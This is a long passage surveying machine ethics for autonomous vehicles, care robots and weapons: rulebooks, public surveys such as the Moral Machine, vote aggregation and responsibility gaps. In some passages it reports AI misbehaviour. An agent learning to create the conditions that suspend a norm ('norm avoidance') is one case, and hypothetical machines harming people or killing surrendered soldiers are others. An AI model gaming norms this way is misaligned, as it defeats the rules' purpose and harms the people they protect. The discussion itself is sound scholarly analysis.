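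The Department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because too few automated vehicles run in Britain to provide the data and collision figures would arrive only after the government had authorised a vehicle. Those are good reasons, but the draft then relies on the assumption that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will also be as safe as careful drivers. Examiners can assume this about people because they know how people tend to fail. They don't need to check that someone who brakes for a child in a coat will also brake for a child in a dinosaur costume. Software may not generalise in the same way. The Act provides a partial safeguard by requiring the transport secretary to report every year on how the vehicles actually perform.

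The draft is also least specific where the moral choices are hardest. Under its sixth principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but the draft does not specify how much extra danger to cyclists would be disproportionate if passengers became much safer. An engineer would still have to decide that.

### How a rulebook ranks manoeuvres

Even clear laws conflict, and a car needs a way to decide which one to break. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method they developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. It has three parts:

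- A realization is one possible course of events, including the movements of the car and everyone around it.
- A rule is a function that gives each realization a violation score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance.
- A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order, which may be incomplete. Developers can rank one rule above another, give them equal rank, or leave them unranked.

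The scores measure how badly the car breaks a rule. The score for a speed limit might be the number of seconds spent above it, and the score for a rule against hitting people might be the energy of the impact. If the car cannot avoid breaking a rule, it can use the scores to select the action that breaks it least.

To compare two realizations x and y, the planner looks at every rule on which x scores worse. Realization x is at least as good as y if, for each of those rules, x scores better on some other rule of higher rank. In symbols, x ≲ y if

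for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

where r′ > r means that r′ has higher priority. If developers have ranked all the rules in a single line, this amounts to comparing the scores on the top rule and moving down only to break ties. It is close to asking which manoeuvre breaks the less important rule, but it also covers two manoeuvres that break the same rule to different degrees. With an incomplete ranking, there may be no winner.

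### Passing a stopped van

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane, beside a solid line. The ranking here follows an example from Censi and colleagues, with a rule against collisions added at the top. Not getting stuck behind an obstacle ranks second. Leaving a metre of space beside the van and staying on the correct side of the line come next, with neither ranked above the other. Keeping the path short ranks last. The measurements are invented.

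| Manoeuvre | Collision (impact speed, m/s) | Stuck (1 = yes) | Space missing beside van (m) | Distance over line (m) | Path length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Cross the line a little | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 40.2 |
| Cross the line a lot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 40.6 |

Compared with waiting, crossing the line a little scores worse on the line rule and on path length. But it scores better on avoiding getting stuck, which outranks both, so it beats waiting. Squeezing past beats waiting for the same reason. Crossing a little also beats crossing a lot, because it scores better on two rules and no worse on the rest.

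The rulebook does not settle whether the car should squeeze past or cross the line a little, because squeezing past leaves less space, crossing breaks the rule about the line, and no higher rule separates the two options. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful freedom for manufacturers. The car crosses if the developer ranks space above the line, and squeezes past if the developer reverses the ranking. When Censi and colleagues tried the two rankings on a similar case, the planner produced both results.

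If a car is coming the other way, so that crossing the line would cause a crash at 8 metres per second, both crossing manoeuvres lose to waiting, because avoiding collisions outranks everything else. But squeezing past still beats waiting, and would do so even with a centimetre to spare, since no shortage of space can outweigh a higher-ranked rule. GenEth's driving principle, which counted staying in lane in favour of an action regardless of the harm, had the same kind of flaw.

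A developer could fix it by giving a minimum distance priority over avoiding getting stuck, or by counting the car as stuck only after the van has stood there for a minute. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if necessary, provided the road is clear, but it does not specify how many seconds a car should wait before treating a van as stationary.

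### Fault and harm

Law also brings in ideas that serve purposes other than preventing harm. Courts need to know who was at fault in a crash, and Censi and colleagues tested a car that acts on that distinction. In their experiment, the planner detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a crash.

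When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to brake and reduced the impact speed. When collisions that were the car's fault counted as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way at a higher speed, because the other driver would be to blame.

That choice has some merit. The driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong, and people may reasonably object to a car that swerves into them to make someone else's accident less severe. But a company also has a financial reason to prefer crashes that are not its fault. Censi and colleagues say that regulators, not engineers, should set such priorities, after public discussion. The British draft seems to lean towards reducing harm. Under one of its principles, vehicles should minimise the potential for harm when safety risks occur, but that principle does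 not mention fault.

The number of such choices grows with the number of rules. NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, sorted into about a dozen priority groups. They consider the whole ordering open to discussion except that human safety comes first.

Their method does make it easier to adapt one country's rulebook for another. They prove that developers can rank previously unranked rules, or add a new rule below all the others, without reversing any strict preference already in the rulebook. The proof does not cover a new law that belongs near the top. If a legislature required more space around stopped vehicles, for example, developers would have to recheck how the car chose between manoeuvres that previously broke no rules.

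### Discretion, exceptions and custom

Traffic law works partly because people use judgement in applying it. For example, a driver edges over a line to let an ambulance through, and a police officer who sees it does nothing. Defenders of the role view can reply that much of this judgement can be written down as exceptions. A regulator can also still use discretion, as the officer did, in deciding whether a car's breach deserves a penalty.

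*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on exceptions to norms (Alcaraz, 2026), partly supports the reply. Alcaraz trains software that learns by trial and error, supervised by automated advisors that represent different stakeholders and argue over whether a norm applies in the current situation. One reason can suspend a norm and another can restore it. For example, an ambulance behind the car might suspend the rule against crossing a line, and an oncoming lorry would restore it. Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts such reasons from data, because writing them by hand takes too long. He tested the supervised software in simulated taxi worlds, which are far simpler than real streets.

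Alcaraz's thesis describes a danger of allowing exceptions to norms, called norm avoidance. A learning system may discover that it can bring about the conditions that suspend a norm. A car that is allowed to cross the line whenever its lane is blocked could learn to choose lanes blocked by parked vans, if crossing there saved time. Human drivers look for loopholes too, but a court can reject an excuse that defeats the purpose of the law. Alcaraz proposes ways to discourage norm avoidance during training, which give designers some defence if they anticipate the problem.

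Custom can also differ from the written law. On many roads most people drive slightly above the limit and the police tolerate it. Copying what drivers do is not a safe solution, because behaviour is not right just because it is common, as Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. They discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because its designers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians for it to copy. On a crowded New York street, they suggest, it might have learned to jostle people instead.

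Similarly, under the British draft, developers who compare a vehicle with human drivers should use data that represent drivers who are sober, attentive and "follow traffic rules". But under another principle, a vehicle should be predictable to other road users, who may expect it to drive as they do. One respondent to an earlier government consultation warned that overcautious automated vehicles might provoke aggressive driving.

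Defenders of law-based norms can argue that a car should adapt its driving style to local custom but still obey the law. Rulebooks allow this, since developers can let a car learn how much space local drivers leave while keeping higher-priority safety rules fixed. The argument seems good enough for speeding, because a car that obeys the limit delays its passengers somewhat and irritates some drivers, and the legislature can change an unreasonable limit. Some breaches don't involve custom, as when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, violating a clear norm.

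### Duties written for people

Nursing is harder to hand over to a machine than driving because more of the job depends on noticing how someone feels. When a patient refuses a pill, a nurse may see that the patient is frightened and stop asking. Professional codes can leave the number of reminders open because they are written for people who can notice this. A robot that cannot notice fear lacks an ability the code depends on, even if engineers copy the code exactly. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) examines this problem for AI in social roles generally. Machines probably lack conscious experience and do not get tired, and both differences may affect how well they carry out the duties of a human relationship.

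Defenders reply that the duty stays with the nurse and the care home, and that the robot inherits only a limited task, such as stopping after a refusal and telling a nurse. Because the robot doesn't tire, it may even help, especially at night. This division of work is sensible if a nurse is available. But care homes want robots largely because they are short of staff, and a robot that refers every refusal to a nurse saves less of the nurse's time. The more the home depends on the robot, the less likely it is that anyone will be there to notice what the robot missed.

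*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) raises the more fundamental objection that systems built to optimise cannot be governed by norms at all. They can only imitate agents that are, much as a recording can repeat a witness's words without being a witness. For many purposes this doesn't matter. A speed limiter keeps a lorry within the law without understanding it, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that its approach does not require treating AI systems as legal persons. The objection is more worrying in practice, because *Agency and Architectural Limits* holds that the imitation breaks down in new situations, under deliberate manipulation and when objectives conflict. Testers can and should check whether a particular care robot fails in those conditions, because a confused or frightened patient is likely to produce them.

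The law of war relies on being able to punish the person who breaks it. Nobody can punish a weapon, even one with software to block unlawful attacks, such as the "ethical governor" proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Defenders of these weapons reply that the law should punish the people behind them. Britain's draft principles for autonomous vehicles take this approach, making a regulated body responsible for compliance rather than the vehicle. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* offers a philosophical basis for holding people responsible. If a system responds to the reasons a person has because of her role, she can be responsible for what it does.

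According to the paper, this works only where such a person exists. An officer who sends a drone into a valley to destroy armoured vehicles, knowing what it can recognise, is responsible for the vehicles it destroys. If it attacks a school bus because of an error that neither she nor the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen, there may be a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone to account because a machine made the choice. A state could reduce such gaps by making commanders or manufacturers liable without proof of fault (strict liability). That would give victims a claim to compensation, but punishing an officer for something she could not have foreseen is hard to defend.

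Soldiers' own morality can also restrain them, as well as the threat of punishment. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, drawing on the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, notes that the duties of a role are not absolute and can conflict with the holder's private morality. Some soldiers refuse to fire on civilians because they find the order repugnant, whether or not they expect a trial. Engineers could program a weapon to reject unlawful orders, but they would be working for the army that gives those orders.

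## Norms drawn from the public and the people affected

The democratic argument for consulting the public is that people who bear a risk should have a say in how much of it they bear. A cyclist, for example, has more to lose from a car that passes too close than the engineer or ethicist who chose the passing distance. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, add the practical argument that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should resolve moral dilemmas, their work would be useless if citizens disagreed and refused to use the cars.

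Who should be asked depends on which of the two arguments is used. A company that only wants acceptance can survey its customers, and can also try to change their minds with advertising. Fairness requires asking people who may never ride in the car, such as the cyclist.

### Cars that people praise but would not buy

Whether possible customers accept a car that would sacrifice its passenger depends partly on how many people it would save. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys of people in the United States in 2015 for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

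The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, in some cases with a family member. Those with family aboard still rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not. But on a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car that would do this was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave killing the passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 for their own.

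Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each person is tempted not to. Governments often respond to such dilemmas by making cooperation compulsory, for example by requiring vaccination before a child starts school. Most participants disliked that solution for autonomous vehicles. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying one was 59 without a law requiring such sacrifices and 21 with it. Such a law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented, by keeping people in human-driven cars that crash more often.

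These figures may overstate the dilemma. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimised casualties, and most cars carry only the driver. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, which may not reflect real situations. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves thought opinion might shift.

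The market has also changed, since robotaxi passengers hail a ride instead of buying a car. Probably few of Waymo's passengers have asked whom the car would sacrifice. People seem willing to ride without knowing the answer, which weakens the practical argument for consulting the public about rare dilemmas but not the argument from fairness.

### The Moral Machine

Three researchers from the social dilemma study also worked on the Moral Machine, a far larger study run through a website launched in June 2016. The site shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Each session has 13 dilemmas. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

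The dilemmas varied nine factors: whether the potential victims were human or animal, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, crossing legally or illegally, and whether saving them required the car to swerve. Awad and colleagues measured each preference as the difference between the probabilities of sparing one kind of character and sparing the other. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

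For age, the difference was 0.49. Since each dilemma spares exactly one group, visitors saved the younger characters about three times out of four. This doesn't establish a broad consensus, because the difference would also be 0.49 if 49% of visitors always saved the young and the other 51% ignored age completely. Visitors had to choose one of the two outcomes, so those who thought age should make no difference couldn't say so. They could only choose on some other ground, such as always keeping the car on course, and the published average doesn't show how many did.

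The preference for the young conflicts with the only official guidance that existed at the time. In 2017, the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain its decision, and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child to save an adult. They do not claim, however, that governments should give way to public opinion.

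Opinion also varied by region. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the pattern of their answers:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, along with France and some territories that were once under French rule.

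The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. A manufacturer that followed local opinion would therefore program its cars to favour children more in France than in Japan. People in countries with more economic inequality also favoured characters of high social status more strongly.

Visitors chose to take part, so the huge sample does not make the results representative. Awad and colleagues think their sample resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people most likely to adopt driverless cars early. That makes it better suited to studying acceptance than to studying what everyone at risk wants. The dilemmas also treated outcomes as certain, as GenEth's scores do, so millions of answers about failed brakes give little evidence of how much risk to a cyclist visitors would accept to save a few seconds.

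### Turning clicks into votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to build a program that makes such choices. They intended it as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. It works in four steps:

1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes from each voter.
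2. Learn a model of each voter's preferences from those choices.
3. Average the models into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, score the available options with the averaged model and choose the highest.

Each model is a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children killed. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding them up gives the outcome's score. The model allows for some randomness in people's choices. The probability that a voter picks outcome x over outcome z is

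Φ(β · (x − z))

where β is the voter's list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%.

Suppose there are only three voters, and only two features matter: how many people die and how many of the dead are passengers. The car can stay on course and kill two pedestrians, or swerve into a wall and kill its one passenger. The weights below are invented.

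| Voter | Weight per death | Extra weight per passenger death | Score for staying | Score for swerving | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 0 | −4 | −2 | Swerve |
| Second | −2 | −1 | −4 | −3 | Swerve |
| Third | −2 | −8 | −4 | −10 | Stay |
| Average | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | Stay |

Two of the three voters would swerve, but the averaged model stays on course because the third voter's large weight on passengers outweighs the other two. The program infers large weights from consistent choices, so a voter who always saves the passengers has more influence than one who thinks each case through and sometimes wavers. A click does not record how strongly anyone feels, so this influence is hard to justify by arguing, as some people would, that strong feelings should count for more.

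Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once the models are averaged, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, would accept the option with the highest average score. The decision to average the models therefore needs defending more than the choice of voting rule does.

For the full system, they learned models of 1,303,778 voters from about 18 million choices. They then compared the averaged model's choice with the result of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten, so reversals like the one in the table seem to be rare.

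But the test only compares the averaged model with the other models, so it cannot show whether any of them match what the voters would want. The program had to learn 23 weights for each voter from an average of about 14 choices. In a simulation with 20 features and 30 choices per voter, the learned models picked the right winner only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many voters. Averaging should reduce random mistakes, but it will not remove a prejudice that most voters share.

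### Who makes the choice

The Moral Machine varies who dies and always leaves the choice to the car. *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (Verdiesen, 2020) instead varied the weapon and kept the actions and the outcome the same. Verdiesen, a major in the Dutch army, surveyed 239 military and civilian employees of the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Each read about a drone with a human operator, an autonomous weapon described neutrally, or an autonomous weapon that could plan and set its own goals.

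Respondents had more trust and confidence in the human-operated drone than in the autonomous weapons, and supported its actions more. They also thought it showed more respect for human dignity, and the autonomous weapons made them more anxious. But they judged the actions equally fair. Respondents attributed more thought, free will and goal-setting to the neutrally described autonomous weapon than to the drone with an operator, although Verdiesen had expected military staff to see an autonomous weapon as just another tool.

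If these results hold up, people care who makes a lethal choice as well as how it turns out, and a poll about outcomes alone won't measure this. The evidence is thin, though. Verdiesen drew her list of values from an online survey and interviews with six experts, but acknowledges that she had no objective method for the final selection. The neutral scenario also ended with 32 more respondents than the human-operated one. People expecting a survey about autonomous weapons may have dropped out when shown an ordinary drone, which could have distorted the comparison.

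A larger problem for the democratic case is that the respondents work for the ministry that would use the weapons, while the people most at risk live near the targets. Verdiesen proposes a version of the Moral Machine for autonomous weapons, starting with a password-protected trial because the subject is sensitive. This could reach a more varied public, but civilians in a war zone would be among the hardest people to include.

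### Learning from two raters

Developers now routinely train chatbots on people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a simulated car that cannot brake in time and must choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

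Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios and a codebook that identified the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties in each. Two raters, who were attending college or had a college education but had no training in ethical theory, then compared pairs of actions and chose the more ethical one. A program trained on this feedback matched the codebook in 42.5% of the test scenarios. Without the feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The researchers conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm, and that the program learned human ethics as people practise it.

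The program's choices make that reading doubtful. It swerved right but never left, although left was the codebook's answer in half the scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored higher. Neither a preference for self-sacrifice nor a reluctance to swerve explains this difference. A reward model that had learned quirks in a small set of judgements might explain it, and Mbrice and colleagues report that theirs overfitted to noise in the feedback.

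A sample of two is enough to show that human feedback can pull a driving program far from the rule its designers intended, even when the program can learn that rule without feedback. That is a useful warning for developers. The sample is too small to show what people in general prefer, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, and when two raters disagree, nobody can tell which of them is unusual. The low score measures agreement with a rule about minimising casualties. The raters may have had good reasons to reject that rule, so the score isn't necessarily a sign of moral failure.

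### From opinion to obligation

Kim and colleagues object to relying on surveys for the same reason they warn against copying common behaviour. Facts about what people believe cannot by themselves establish what a machine ought to do. Philosophers call inferring the second from the first the naturalistic fallacy. A designer could add the premise that machines ought to reflect human preferences, but that premise is false as it stands, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

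Kim and colleagues consider a culture that places less value on the lives of an ethnic minority. Cars that followed its preferences would also give those lives less weight. The Moral Machine avoids this result only because its designers left race out of the dilemmas. Kim and colleagues argue that this omission was itself an ethical choice, and that it makes the results neither an accurate picture of the culture nor a sound ethical standard. The designers did include social status, so a car that learned from those answers would carry a country's inequality into decisions about who gets hit.

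Defenders of public input have a good reply to the charge of fallacy. They can start from the moral premise that people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in it, which doesn't require the majority to be right. An election likewise gives a government authority to act even if the voters chose badly. But democracies also limit what a majority may do to a minority, so defenders who give this reply must accept similar limits on a car's programming.

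Kim and colleagues do find a use for facts about public opinion. In some places, drivers on a main road expect others to pull out in front of them, and they make allowances. Elsewhere, the same move is dangerous because nobody expects it. To work out which action is safe, a car needs to know what local drivers expect, but the principle that it should avoid causing harm does not come from a survey.

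### Filtering and deliberation

One remedy for prejudice is to filter preferences before counting them. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that features such as gender and profession perhaps should not affect who lives. They want developers to add legal and ethical principles over time, and to use the vote only where those principles don't settle a question. The German ban on distinctions by age could be one such filter.

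A filter can change the result of a vote without anyone changing their mind. In the three-voter example, a rule against giving passengers' lives extra weight would leave the number of deaths as the only factor, and swerving would then come out ahead in all three voters' models. The authority for a filter has to come from outside the vote it corrects, such as from ethicists, courts or a legislature. A legislature is the most democratic of these, since the public can replace its members if it dislikes the filter.

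Deliberation addresses a different weakness, that people often answer quickly and know little about the subject. Participants who hear evidence and discuss it can change their views or reject the question, whereas nobody on the Moral Machine can answer that the car should have slowed down earlier. Noothigattu and some colleagues later used their voting method to distribute donated food in Pittsburgh, with a few dozen voters who included donors, recipients and delivery volunteers. Many answered up to 100 questions each, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. The project fell short of full deliberation, but it shows that informed people who take their time can give a program much better data.

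Such exercises are slow and expensive, and a small panel may not represent everyone at risk. Replacing people with language models would be cheaper, but the norms would no longer come from the people affected. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on different economic theories of motivation. Both favoured cars that save more lives, but the self-interested version's stated willingness to buy one fell when its family was at risk, while the other version's did not. The models' answers therefore depended on how they had been trained.

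Consultation is simplest in elder care, where the person most affected can often say how many reminders they want, and other people's views of robots matter much less. On the roads, a panel could help decide how much extra risk to cyclists is disproportionate, a question the British draft principles leave open. Engineers would have to estimate how passing distance changes the risk, and cyclists and passengers could then debate how much is acceptable.

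## Leaving moral decisions to people and limiting the machine

Ethicists, legislators and the public could all supply norms for a machine to apply. The fourth view is that people, not machines, should make moral decisions, and that engineers should restrict each machine to work it can do without moral judgement.

### The case against moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) defend this view in a much-discussed paper, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral questions, beyond safety and security, without human input at the time. The elder-care robot that ranks its actions by the Andersons' ethical principle would probably count as one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that are supposedly capable of moral reasoning, and put the burden of proof on those who want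 to build them.

Researchers often argue that robots will need moral reasoning because they will work in hospitals, care homes and wars. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such a place without having a moral role. The AI system Corti listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack. A life may depend on the alert, but the operator still decides what to do. Similarly, a therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

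They also think ordinary engineering is a better way to prevent harm. Lifts have sensors that stop the doors closing on people, and lawnmowers have guards over their blades. If engineers cannot predict what a complex robot will do, they can limit where it operates. A Go-playing program's next move is unpredictable but harmless, because the program only plays Go.

One of their examples concerns machines that stop people from doing wrong. A woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car prevents it from starting. The rule against drunk driving is a good one, but enforcing it here could get her killed. The example is awkward for their position, though, because a breathalyser is a simple safety device with no moral reasoning. A machine that could weigh the danger might have let her go. An override button would also have let her go, and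 would have left the decision to her.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough when a robot could cause harm by doing nothing, or when one person's safety conflicts with another's or with a different value. A robot designed only for safety might try to make a patient take her pills every time, whatever she wanted. When a car has to brake in an emergency, there is no time to ask anyone whom it should endanger.

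These examples show that somebody must decide how the machine will act, but they don't show that the machine must decide. Designers could have the care robot stop after one refusal and notify a nurse, which would respect the patient's choice without the robot doing any moral reasoning. Part of the disagreement is over what to call such a robot. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, a joint reply by machine ethicists, Poulsen, Anderson and colleagues (2019) count a machine as implicitly ethical if its designers built it to avoid unethical consequences. By that standard, the robot that stops after one refusal is already a moral agent, though van Wynsberghe and Robbins would probably just call it a safe robot.

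Keeping moral decisions with people still requires norms, because people have to set the machine's limits, and so they make more of the decisions in advance. A fixed limit on a care robot also works better for a vitamin pill than for a heart drug, since missing a dose of the heart drug can be dangerous. Designers can add exceptions for dangerous missed doses, but each one brings the robot closer to the weighing of values that van Wynsberghe and Robbins oppose.

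Critics also worry that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the ability to make those decisions well. Formosa and Ryan accept this as a reason for caution, particularly in care work, but not as a reason to avoid such machines everywhere.

*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* gives a more fundamental reason to doubt that machines can be moral agents. Even if a car behaved exactly like a virtuous driver, it would not act for the right reasons, because it does not experience its situation. This may well be true, but a pedestrian's safety depends mainly on how the car behaves. Its lack of moral agency matters more after a crash, when people want to hold someone responsible.

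### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails when a machine changes its own rules during use, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict its behaviour.

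Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot pet. It learns that galloping saves battery power, starts to gallop around the apartment, and injures a small child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents instructed it to gallop. The gallop is not simply a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot close.

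Matthias's argument applies best to machines that keep learning after they are sold. A company that trains a car's software, tests it and then freezes it until the next release has much more control. It may not be able to read the rules inside a neural network, but it chose to put that network on the road. Matthias allows for this kind of responsibility when he says the maker of a self-adjusting lift might be to blame for selling it without proper warnings. He also notes that people can inspect and correct programs whose rules are explicit. The responsibility gap should therefore be smaller for a robot that follows a written principle, like those GenEth produces.

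Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extends the problem to war. He describes an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine, and rejects all three. Blaming the programmers or the officer becomes less fair as the machine becomes more independent, and a machine cannot be meaningfully punished.

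Sparrow therefore considers it wrong to use such weapons at all. He thinks a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for each death. Otherwise, he argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin. In his view, the relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

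The aircraft in his example has its own goals and reasons, which makes it much more independent than the drones flying in 2026. With those drones, the gap arises mainly from errors that nobody could have foreseen.

Some philosophers think people can close the responsibility gap by assigning responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, which they call a "blank check". For civilian machines, Formosa and Ryan suggest laws that make manufacturers or owners liable, or compulsory insurance for users of autonomous vehicles. They compare this to dog owners' responsibility for animals they don't fully control. They acknowledge that insurance may not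 satisfy people who want to see an individual punished.

A promise to take the blame for what a machine does could help people control it, though the promise alone isn't enough. A general who expected to answer for every death would have a strong reason to reject a weapon she did not understand, but this helps only if she has the power to reject it. An army that asked a junior operator without that power to accept the same responsibility would only be deciding in advance whom to blame.

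### Tracking reasons and tracing people

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define control in a way that does not require a person to approve every action. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

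Suppose a car passes a cyclist with 60 centimetres to spare. Its engineers don't want it to frighten cyclists, but they have given it no way to detect fear. The car tracks their reason for not hitting the cyclist but not their reason for not scaring him. The tracing condition can still hold if a safety manager knew how closely the car would pass and approved that distance.

Suppose a daughter sets her elderly mother's care robot to repeat its reminders until her mother takes her pill. The manufacturer knows how the robot behaves after a refusal but expects families to supervise it. The daughter accepts responsibility for her mother's care but doesn't know what the robot does when she is out. Each meets half of the tracing condition, which requires one person to meet all of it. The tracking condition is also harder to apply here, because the daughter wants the pill taken and her mother wants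 to be left alone. A robot that responds perfectly to the daughter's reasons may not respond to her mother's, and the definition alone doesn't settle whose reasons should prevail.

If the people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone wanted to attack only military objectives, it failed the tracking condition, because it could not identify who used the propane tanks it was probably targeting. It may still have met the tracing condition, because anyone who sent the drone over a city knowing that its software targeted propane tanks could foresee that it might attack civilian property. Knowing whom to blame is therefore not evidence that the weapon was under adequate control.

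### When a vehicle must hand over

Engineers can turn these conditions into limits on what a machine may decide. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, do this by extending the operational design domain, which normally covers factors such as place and weather. Their value-aligned operational design domain also specifies which goals a vehicle may sacrifice on its own and when it must hand a conflict to someone else. The goals may have a complete or partial ranking. Each domain has conditions for entering it, remaining in it and leaving it.

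In one example, a car on a motorway may trade off lower emissions, shorter travel time and smoother traffic, with none ranked above the others. It may start making these trade-offs if it does not plan to leave the motorway within the next 60 seconds, and may continue while traffic stays normal and its planned exit is at least 30 seconds away. The driver has agreed to a journey up to 20% longer than necessary. If the car becomes 85% confident that the journey will exceed that limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it becomes 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

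Setting the numbers also involves moral choices. A car that is 80% sure of breaking its agreement with the driver will carry on without asking. This hardly matters when the agreement is about arriving 12 minutes late on an hour's journey, but the same threshold would be alarming if the agreement were about how much danger to impose on cyclists.

Rakow and colleagues discuss a conflict that a car may not recognise, in which cyclists feel intimidated by legal but close passes. Developers can give the car sensors to detect signs of discomfort, disable close passes, or give travel time less weight. The researchers recommend simulating such encounters and discussing them with the people affected before the car goes into service. Cyclists might then mention splashing or noise, which a rule about distance would not cover.

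They leave open how often a vehicle may neglect a value before it counts as misaligned. They suggest, among other options, a quota, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. A car could meet that quota by prioritising the environment on empty country roads and efficiency in towns, where its fumes do more harm.

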